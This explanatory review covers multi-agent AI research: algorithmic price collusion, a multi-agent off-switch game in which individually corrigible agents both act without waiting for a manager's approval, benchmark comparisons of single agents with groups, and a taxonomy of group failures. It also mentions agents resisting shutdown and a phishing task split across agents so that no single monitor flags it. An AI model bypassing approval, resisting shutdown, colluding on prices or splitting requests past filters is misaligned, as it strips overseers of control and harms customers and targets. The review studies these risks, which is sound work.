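Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost. In each round they set their prices simultaneously, all customers buy at the lowest price, and sellers tied for that price split the customers equally. Let π be a monopolist's profit per round, and let δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next round.

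Suppose each seller follows a simple rule: charge the monopoly price until somebody undercuts it, then sell at cost forever. A seller who keeps to this earns π/n in every round, which is worth

(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

A seller who shaves a cent off the price wins every customer and earns almost π, but only once. After that, everyone sells at cost and nobody makes a profit. Keeping the price high is therefore worthwhile if

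π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For three sellers the threshold is 0.67, and for eight it is 0.875. If the monopoly profit is $120 per round, three sellers make $40 each. With δ at 0.7, $40 in every round is worth $133, which is more than the $120 a seller could make once by undercutting the others. Eight sellers make only $15 each, worth $50 at the same δ, so any of them would do better to undercut.

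More competitors should therefore make collusion harder, but the effect may be tiny when software sets prices. A firm that discounts money at 5 percent a year and changes its prices daily has a δ of about 0.9999 from one round to the next, so the condition holds for more than 7,000 sellers.

Two other assumptions are more likely to fail. The sellers have to notice undercutting quickly. If a price cut stays secret for two rounds, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/n, which raises the threshold for three sellers from 0.67 to 0.82. The sellers also can't know which round is the last. Nobody could punish undercutting in that round, so everyone would undercut, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

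Even when the condition holds, high prices are only one possible outcome. Selling at cost in every round is also stable, because no seller can gain by changing its own price. The derivation doesn't explain how sellers would settle on the high price without talking. A later section covers whether language models do this in simulated markets.

### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a reason an agent might want to be corrigible. The agent in the game wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

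Suppose the agent estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to the person. Acting is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the person to decide, and the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +4, so waiting is worth 2 on average. Waiting is best because the person has information that the agent lacks.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that this can break down when there are two agents. In their model the person makes mistakes, and approves an action worth *u* with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1). A higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth +1 only 73 percent of the time. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it prefers to wait exactly when

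|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

In other words, an agent waits if its uncertainty is large compared with how good or bad it expects the action to be.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. If only one campaign runs, the firm gets that campaign's value, u₁ or u₂. If both run, they share a budget and the firm gets 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a variance of 1. The manager knows the true values but chooses with β = 1. The table gives the agents' expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

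| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. When agent 2 switches off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching without asking, so it waits, and the same is true with the roles reversed. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41 against 0.39), and if agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable pair of choices, where neither agent gains by changing its own, is for both to launch, even though both would expect more if both waited.

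The agents receive the same real payoff here, so their goals don't conflict, but they disagree about the facts. If agent 1 waits, the manager may run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

The formula for a single agent also explains why agent 1 doesn't wait. If campaign 2 is going to run anyway, launching campaign 1 changes the result by 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.38, not much less than the 0.48 it expects from its campaign alone. But sharing the budget reduces the variance from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the expected gain above which the agent stops waiting from 0.5 to 0.16. Since 0.38 is above the new limit, the agent launches without asking.

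Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible in a group of any size. But this can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. Suppose agent 1 expects its campaign to be worth 0.4 on its own, and running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. With the other campaign running, agent 1 expects its own to add 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5.

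The failure depends on the agents expecting the manager to make mistakes. If the manager always picked the best option, waiting could never do worse than acting, because the manager could choose whatever the agent would have chosen. The example also starts with an expected value of 0.48, very close to the 0.5 at which an agent would stop waiting. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values, but leave those results for a longer version of the paper. The agents also choose at the same time and can't communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it might help to let one agent go first and show that it is willing to wait.

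In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries' cyberdefense systems. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, and a system should act if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. The countries have different interests, so the example falls outside the formal model, but it may be closer to how people imagine such a crisis.

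Other safety properties can also fail to carry over from the members to the group. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that this happens with monitoring and dangerous capabilities. For example, a criminal could ask one agent for a list of a company's staff, another for a polite email about a password change, and a third for a copy of a login page. A filter that checks each request separately could approve all three, even though the answers can be combined into a phishing attack. Anderson and Hammond both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, but this argument doesn't depend on the off-switch model.

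### Whether language models fit the assumptions

This mathematics cannot establish whether agents built on language models meet its assumptions. A developer chooses how many agents to run and which agents may message which others, but not how independent their errors are or how much they value the next round.

Some of these properties are fairly easy to measure. Researchers can give several agents the same questions and count how often they make the same mistake. They can also test how well agents pass on information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) does this with artificial cases where the best possible prediction is known exactly. In one task, one agent knows an error code and another has the manual that gives the right response to each code. If the pair fails, the researchers can check whether the message left out a necessary fact or the receiving agent misused a complete message,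 and better messages would fix only the first problem.

δ is harder to identify for a language model. A pricing agent might keep prices high because its instructions mention long-term profit, or because it learned from business writing that price wars are bad. It could do so even when, according to the condition, undercutting is more profitable. It could also undercut when keeping prices high would earn more, because it doesn't plan ahead.

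The off-switch results need still stronger assumptions, some of which are doubtful even for a single agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the original guarantee can fail if the agent miscalculates the probabilities. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. A language model might also wait for approval just because its training rewarded asking first. If so, its opinion of the manager's judgment wouldn't matter, and it might wait in the advertising example where Agrawal and colleagues' agents would act.

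## Controlled comparisons of one agent with many

The most direct way to find out whether a group of agents helps is to give the same tasks to one agent and to several, and compare the results. Several research teams have done this and found that groups did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. It isn't always clear that the single agent and the group had the same resources.

### Why budgets must match

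Suppose an agent solves 40 percent of a set of programming problems on each attempt, and running the program shows whether the attempt worked. If attempts are independent, three agents that each try once will together solve 78 percent (1 − 0.6³), which is 38 points more than one agent that tries once. But one agent that tries three times also solves 78 percent, so the group's whole advantage comes from the extra attempts.

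A fair test therefore needs a matched budget, but researchers disagree about what to match. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, report a pilot in which a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Each agent in a group has to read its own instructions and messages, so if total tokens were matched, rereading would use up much of the group's budget. If only written tokens are matched, the group's rereading isn't counted. Yang and Shi match written tokens, while Tran and Kiela match only the tokens used for thinking, and both choices somewhat favor groups.

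### Results on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, and earlier versions give different figures. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the five architectures described earlier, using six benchmarks and the same prompts and tools. Most groups had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the design called for one. The table shows a single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower the best and worst groups scored, in relative terms.

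| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across several websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
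| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all benchmarks and architectures, groups did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

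The execution traces suggest why the two extremes differ. On a finance question, one subagent could read company filings while others looked at the news and the company's operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent searched these sources one after another and covered less.

In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six pieces of diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two agents had nothing useful to do, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, but coordinating them still used up some of the budget.

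The budgets probably did not match. Kim and colleagues say that they equalized the maximum number of steps and that each system used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. However, according to their appendix, a single agent could take 10 steps, while the three subagents in a centralized group could take 45 in total. They also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized groups, although both succeeded on about 46 percent of tasks. The groups must therefore have used about three times as many tokens overall.

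Because the groups used extra computation, their losses are more convincing than their gains. They did badly at PlanCraft even with this advantage, and would probably have done worse under a stricter limit. On Finance Agent, some of the 80.8 percent gain may come from the extra computation, but the experiment can't show how much.

Larger groups also need more turns, roughly three times as many for six agents as for three, according to a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent in a group of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning. But when they varied the group size directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, so the limit seems to depend on the model.

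They also tried mixing strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. In centralized groups, this lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 points compared with using the strong model throughout. Mixed groups did better when the subagents, rather than the orchestrator, used the strong model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 subagents under a Sonnet 3.7 orchestrator scored 42 percent, while the reverse arrangement scored 37 percent. This is a little surprising, given how much depends on the orchestrator's instructions, but it held for all three companies' models.

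### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized groups by a factor of 4.4. The 17.2 figure can't be the ratio of a group's wrong answers to a single agent's, because single agents failed on about 53 percent of tasks, and a group that failed on every task would have less than twice as many failures.

Kim and colleagues estimate how much extra work coordination failures create during a run, based on the tokens in execution traces. They call this measure trace-level error amplification. A single agent counts as 1.0, a hybrid group scores 5.1 and a decentralized one 7.8. The paper gives no formula for the estimate, so the numbers are hard to check.

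The paper defines a simpler task-level measure, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Its average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent groups (a failure rate of 63.0 percent, against 53.4 percent for the single agent) and 1.01 for centralized ones. These ratios are the relevant figures for a developer who wants to know how many more tasks will fail.

The ranking is still plausible, because an orchestrator can notice mistakes that the aggregator in an independent group passes on. But error amplification had no detectable independent effect once the statistical analysis controlled for other measures of coordination.

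### The 45 percent rule

The study's best-known practical claim is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The claim comes from a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination.

The formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it. A formula with only capability, tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little.

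Leaving aside a small term for overlapping work, two parts of the formula involve the number of agents. Let N stand for that number (on a logarithmic scale) and P for the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Together the two parts are

0.040 N − 0.236 P N = N (0.040 − 0.236 P)

More agents raise the predicted score as long as the bracket is positive, which requires

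P < 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

Adding agents helps when the single agent is one standard deviation below average (the bracketed expression is 0.276) and hurts when it is one standard deviation above (−0.196).

The crossing is thus 0.17 standard deviations above the average score, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45 percent. They don't report the average and standard deviation needed for this conversion. The six single-agent scores in the table above average 45.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 points, which would put the crossing nearer 47.5 percent.

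A bigger problem is that the 0.040 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if −0.236 is exactly right, replacing 0.040 with the ends of that interval moves the crossing to about 42 or 53 percent.

It may not be. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, so they don't amount to 260 independent observations. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a cluster-robust correction, which treats each benchmark as one cluster of related results. This raised the p-value of the −0.236 coefficient from 0.004 to 0.105. (The p-value is the chance of finding an effect at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

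The coefficient on the single agent's score survives the correction, so Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding. But the coefficient is positive, which means that groups tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. This is not evidence that adding agents stops helping.

Yang and Shi point out another problem, which arises whenever researchers compare a gain with the baseline used to calculate it. Suppose that every agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, alone or in a group, so that groups make no difference. Each system takes a test of 20 tasks, and luck moves its score up or down by about 11 points. The results would look like this:

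| Single agent's score | Group's average score | Apparent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% (unlucky) | 50% | +10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% (lucky) | 50% | −10 points |

Luck in the single agent's test is the only reason groups appear to help weak agents and hurt strong ones, but a researcher would conclude that the effect is real.

The effect is smaller when agents really do differ in ability. If β is the true slope of the gain against ability, and λ is the share of variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences, Yang and Shi show that the measured slope tends toward

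λβ − (1 − λ)

If true ability varies by 20 points and luck by about 11, λ is 400/(400 + 125), or 0.76. Even if there is no true effect (β = 0), the measured slope is −0.24, so a single agent that scored 20 points above average would seem to lose about 5 points from joining a group.

Kim and colleagues predict scores rather than gains, but the same bias can probably still affect their results. For a single agent, the baseline seems to be the same number as the score being predicted, while a group's score matches the baseline less closely because the single agent's luck doesn't carry over. This would appear in the regression as a negative effect of combining a high baseline with more agents.

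They also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of them. But each system attempted only 20 tasks, and they compared the single agent with whichever of the four groups scored highest. If all five systems were equally good, the best of the four groups would still beat the single agent by about 11 points on average. In three of the Terminal-Bench cases, the best group solved one more task than the single agent.

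Some gains were much larger. GPT-5 nano solved 1 of the 20 SWE-bench tasks alone and 7 in its best groups. It makes sense that an agent that usually fails has more to gain from help, but the evidence doesn't support a precise threshold.

### A test with simulated customers

In an October 2026 study, Yang and Shi tested whether the rule applies to customer service. They registered their plan in advance and published a log of later changes. They used the τ²-bench benchmark, in which an agent helps airline, retail and telecom customers while following a written policy. GPT-5.2 plays the customer, who reveals information gradually and may ask for things the policy forbids.

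The single agent was the benchmark's standard one. In the group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. All three used the same model. The group could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. The single agent had no limit, but it never exceeded the group's limit in the runs used to set that limit.

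The comparison covered about 7,950 conversations, including follow-up tests. In the main analysis, the group's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's, with a confidence interval from 12 to 44 points. Of the 13 combinations of model and customer type that passed basic technical checks, the group did worse in 12 and tied in one. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, the single agent succeeded 91 percent of the time and the group 11 percent.

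Conversations in which the group ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average loss. Yang and Shi therefore removed the token limit for the three combinations where a single agent scored below 45 percent. They also tried a single agent that had the group's token limit and, like the group, planned and reviewed each action.

| Success rate | One agent | Group | Group without a limit | One agent that plans and reviews |
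| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% | 45.3% |

The rule predicts that groups will help in all three rows. They lost in both telecom rows, where the single agent scored clearly below 45 percent, and tied on airline tasks. Without a limit, Flash-Lite's group matched the single agent but typically wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. The rule correctly predicted a loss in all ten cases where the single agent scored clearly above 45 percent, but a rule that groups always lose would have made the same ten predictions.

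Yang and Shi also looked for a gradual decline in the group's gain as models got stronger. To avoid the bias described above, they measured each model's ability by its scores with the other two types of customer. The result was too uncertain to show whether there was a decline.

The test has a serious flaw, which Yang and Shi admit. Only the database agent could see the tool definitions, which list the available tools and the inputs each one takes. The orchestrator had to give orders without knowing what the database agent could do. The plan required the group to carry out at least 90 percent of the orchestrator's orders to change a record exactly as written, but the group did so for only 25 percent. In 13 percent of cases the orchestrator named a tool that didn't exist, and in another 19 percent it used the wrong names for the inputs. The database agent refused or diverted 41 percent of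 the orders.

In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share from about 25 percent to 72 percent (13 of 18 orders). Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix, so an unknown part of the 28-point loss comes from an avoidable mistake. The extra single-agent comparison doesn't separate that part from the rest of the loss, because the single agent could see the definitions. Cognition's manager agents had a similar problem, though, so the mistake isn't unusual.

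The choice of simulated customer may also matter. On airline tasks, the group tied with the single agent when GPT-5.2 played the customer, but scored 10 points higher when GPT-4.1 did. This is the only clear gain in the study, and the difference between the two simulators could be due to chance.

Single agents made 55 wrongful changes to customers' records in 1,950 conversations, and groups of agents made 43 in the same number. Chance could easily explain the difference, so it is weak evidence that a second agent improves safety by stopping the first from making such changes.

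### Questions that need several facts

Customer service tasks are difficult partly because information arrives gradually. Tran and Kiela avoided this complication by giving models questions to answer by thinking alone. Each question requires combining several facts, such as an author's birthplace and the mayor of that town. They compared one agent with five multi-agent designs under six limits on thinking tokens, using Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows average accuracy over two sets of questions.

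| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best group design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (different roles) |

Groups beat the single agent only when the limit was 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela say is too few for any system to reason usefully. The single agent's lead was largest at a limit of 1,000 tokens and almost disappeared at 10,000. The single agents generally used much less than the limit. In a closer analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000, the single agent averaged 217 to 286 thinking tokens, depending on which system got the question right, while a group working in sequence averaged 483 to 565.

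Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested at every budget, may be an exception to the averages. On the harder set of questions, it scored 3 to 5 points higher with debate than alone at every budget of 500 tokens or more, though Tran and Kiela treat these differences as statistical ties. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering also narrowed the gap at most budgets.

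They then examined 1,175 of the harder questions to see how Gemini 2.5 Flash went wrong. Only the single agent was right on 124 of them, and only the sequential group was right on 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This helped when the single agent had missed the right one, but the group also strayed from the question more often. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the group had written down the correct answer and then given a different one.

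Tran and Kiela also corrupted the text the agents worked from, to test the theoretical argument that a group can outperform a single agent that can't use its context well. With Qwen3, the group did better than the single agent when they masked 70 percent of the words or replaced them with random ones, but not when they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences. A group may therefore help with badly corrupted text, but the result gives little support for using one just because a document contains distractions.

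*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied groups of agents that software designs automatically for a task. According to Yang and Shi, these groups mostly did worse than asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, and they cost up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard math questions. This is evidence against elaborate designs rather than against parallel work, because five separate answers and a vote are already a very simple group.

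### The case for groups

Groups also helped outside finance, when Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. Gemini 3.0 Pro found the answer 36 percent of the time alone and 50 percent in a decentralized group. All four group designs beat the single agent for both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which went from 34 percent alone to 48 percent in its best group. GPT-5.2 gained only 3 points, from 45 percent to 48 percent. A hybrid group wasn't the best option for any of the three models, although the regression had predicted it would be for all of them.

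In customer service, adding an agent with the narrower job of checking another's actions also seems to help. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues in which an agent that checked actions against the conversation added 6 to 12 points on τ²-bench's airline tasks, counting only tasks that succeeded four times in a row. The study didn't match budgets between the setups with and without the checker, but its result fits Cognition's experience that one agent can usefully review another's work.

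The strongest case for groups of agents comes from Anthropic's August 2026 search for security vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could coordinate with the others on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and real.

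Anthropic compared this swarm with its usual method, in which agents search assigned parts of the code without communicating with each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm used about 102,000 tokens per vulnerability, and the separate agents used about 310,000.

Most of this advantage may come from where the agents looked. The separate agents had to stay in each project's core code, while the swarm could search wherever it expected to find the most. About half of the swarm's findings were outside the core. When Anthropic counted only vulnerabilities in the core, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. The swarm found vulnerabilities at a fairly steady rate, so an estimated 32 in the core came from its first 6.5 million tokens. That is more than 21, but Anthropic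 describes only one search of each kind with this model.

Both searches found the same 12 vulnerabilities, but the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found, even with four times the tokens. A company that wants to find as many vulnerabilities as possible would benefit from using both methods.

The comparison also can't show whether communicating through the forum helped the agents. To test that, Anthropic would need to run 45 agents that could search anywhere but had no forum. The agents built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of vulnerability, which is some sign that communication helped, and Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to beat uncoordinated search in future. Both methods used many agents, so the experiment provides no evidence that a group beats one agent with the same budget.

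### When a group is likely to help

The best predictor of a gain from using multiple agents is whether the task splits into independent parts. Finance questions and vulnerability searches split easily, unlike crafting a wall. A developer can check this in advance by asking whether a second agent could start useful work before the first one finishes. In a customer service conversation it mostly couldn't, because the next step depends on what the customer says.

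Difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether many agents will outperform one. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and Finance Agent (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42) scored almost the same despite their opposite results. They also based the scores partly on how groups of agents had performed, so the scores couldn't independently predict those results.

They also argue that groups do worse when a task involves many tools. But a decentralized group gained 5.6 percent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and a centralized one lost 19.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, which has two. The statistical evidence for their claim also disappears under the cluster-robust correction.

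A group is also more promising when a single agent usually fails and when another agent checks the results. Groups whose agents worked independently, with no check, were the worst design on five of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks. But these conditions don't guarantee that a group will do better. Yang and Shi's groups had a policy advisor, and they still did worse than the single agent in the two cases where the single agent was weak.

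These findings cover a limited range of models. Kim and colleagues' main results come from the GPT-5 family, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. Yang and Shi used only smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two open Qwen models. Anthropic's search used the more capable Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, but had no single agent for comparison. None of these studies makes a matched comparison of one agent with a group using the strongest models of late 2026. Better models might gain less from a group because they can do more alone, or more because they coordinate better.

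## Records of how teams of agents fail at shared tasks

Researchers read agents' full execution traces to find out why a group of agents did worse than one agent, which a success rate can't show. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labeled the failures in 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks (software packages for building groups of agents). They call their list of failures the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

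### From traces to labels

Six experts began by reading 150 traces from five of the frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and the work took each expert over 20 hours. They noted what went wrong without using a preset list of failures, grouped similar notes, and stopped when new traces showed no new kinds of failure. They identified 14 failure modes.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. They labeled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and did this three times with different traces. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

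κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two people agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failures are absent from most traces, so two people who nearly always answered "absent" would agree most of the time even without reading the traces.

Kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. But that average comes from only 15 traces, and the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements, so newcomers would probably agree less. Kappa was 0.79 in a further round on two frameworks that had not been used to write the definitions.

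OpenAI's o1 model labeled the full set at an average cost of about $1.80 per trace. Cemri and colleagues found that its labels matched human labels 94 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for the roughly 74 percent agreement expected by chance, was 0.77. The model found 77 percent of the failures that people had marked, and 17 percent of the failures it reported were ones people had not marked. The totals are therefore more reliable than the label on any one trace.

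### A labeled trace

One of the shorter traces comes from AG2's setup for math problems, in which an assistant writes Python code and a second agent runs it. The problem is to work out how much a man called John spends at a market. He takes $10,000, buys three goats at $500 each and two cows at $1,500 each, and decides against a $2,000 horse.

1. The assistant works out that John spent $4,500, which is correct.
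2. It then decides to find out how much money he has left, and writes code for that.
3. It gives $5,500 as the final answer.

Cemri and colleagues label this trace as task derailment, because the assistant moved on to a question nobody had asked. They also label it as missing or incomplete verification, because neither agent compared the answer with the question before finishing.

An annotator could also justify the label "disobeyed the task specification", since the task asked for the amount spent. Overlaps like this are one reason the annotators needed several rounds to agree.

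### The most common failures

The table shows how often each mode appears in the latest version of the study. The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labeled failures, not of all runs.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a completed step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
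| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
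| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |

Some later papers give different figures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent for the three groups, based on about 200 traces.

The shares depend heavily on which systems the researchers ran. Two frameworks that imitate software companies, ChatDev and MetaGPT, produced 760 of the 1,642 traces. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. All of them are old by late 2026. Many of the tasks were to write simple programs, such as chess or Sudoku games.

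The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks. Each was tested on different tasks, so the rates don't show which framework is better. The range comes from benchmarks, though some later work presents it as the failure rate of multi-agent systems in production.

A run can succeed despite a labeled failure. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs without telling the labeling model which were which. Failed ChatDev runs averaged 1.35 labeled failures each, and successful ones averaged 1.0. Some modes, such as not recognizing when to stop, appeared only in failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues call these more "fatal". But the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 20 failed and 10 successful ChatDev runs, in which case the stopping problem occurred just twice.

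They consider verification failures less serious because these were also common in successful runs. However, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to label runs with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and found incorrect verification in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Some of that gap follows from the definition, because an agent that approves a wrong answer counts as having checked it incorrectly.

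### Attempts to fix the failures

If the labels identify real causes, fixing those causes should raise the success rate. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev, whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. The chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed, so they rewrote the role instructions to let only a superior end a discussion. They also told the testers to look for unusual cases. In a separate redesign, they sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review.

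| Version | ChatDev, 32 small programs | AG2 with GPT-4, math | AG2 with GPT-4o, math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25.0% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better instructions | 34.4% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The ChatDev gains could be luck. They look large but amount to only three and five more working programs out of 32. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, ChatDev rose only from 89.6 to 91.5 percent. The math results are more reliable because they average six repetitions on 200 problems. Better instructions improved the math results with both models, while the new structure, which added a dedicated verifier, clearly helped only with GPT-4o.

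The new ChatDev structure also allowed extra rounds of work, so some of its gain may come from additional computation. Cemri and colleagues don't consider the improvements substantial. They suspect that fixing failures between agents requires models that are better at working out what other agents know. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) calls these the hardest failures to fix, since better prompts don't help. That may be right, but two case studies are weak evidence for it.

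### Finding the step that caused a failure

MAST's labels describe symptoms. If an agent acts without a fact it needed, another agent may have withheld the fact, the agent may have ignored it, or the framework may have dropped it from the agent's history. Each of these causes would need a different fix.

Several research groups are working on failure attribution, or finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, Who&When, that links failures to particular agents and steps. The simplest method is to show a language model the trace and ask it which agent and step caused the failure, but a plausible answer doesn't prove the cause.

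Changing a step and running the system again is more convincing. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. They replace some of the agents' actions with safe ones, rerun the simulation and measure how much the outcome improves. An action's score is its average effect over many combinations of other actions.

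Suppose a programmer adds a bug and a reviewer approves it without reading the code. The product fails only if both actions stay in place. To measure each action's effect, both are replaced with safe ones and then restored one at a time. If the programmer's action is restored first, it has no effect, because the reviewer still catches the bug. If it is restored second, it causes the failure. Averaged over the two orders, each action has an effect of one half, whereas a search for the first mistake would have attributed the failure only to the programmer.

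Tang and colleagues applied the method to simulated economies, markets and social networks, and found that a few agents usually drove an extreme event. The method would be harder to use on a software team. Tang and colleagues take 1,000 samples per action, so four agents acting five times each would require about 20,000 evaluations. An expert also has to specify a safe alternative to each action, which is much easier for a trade than for a design decision.

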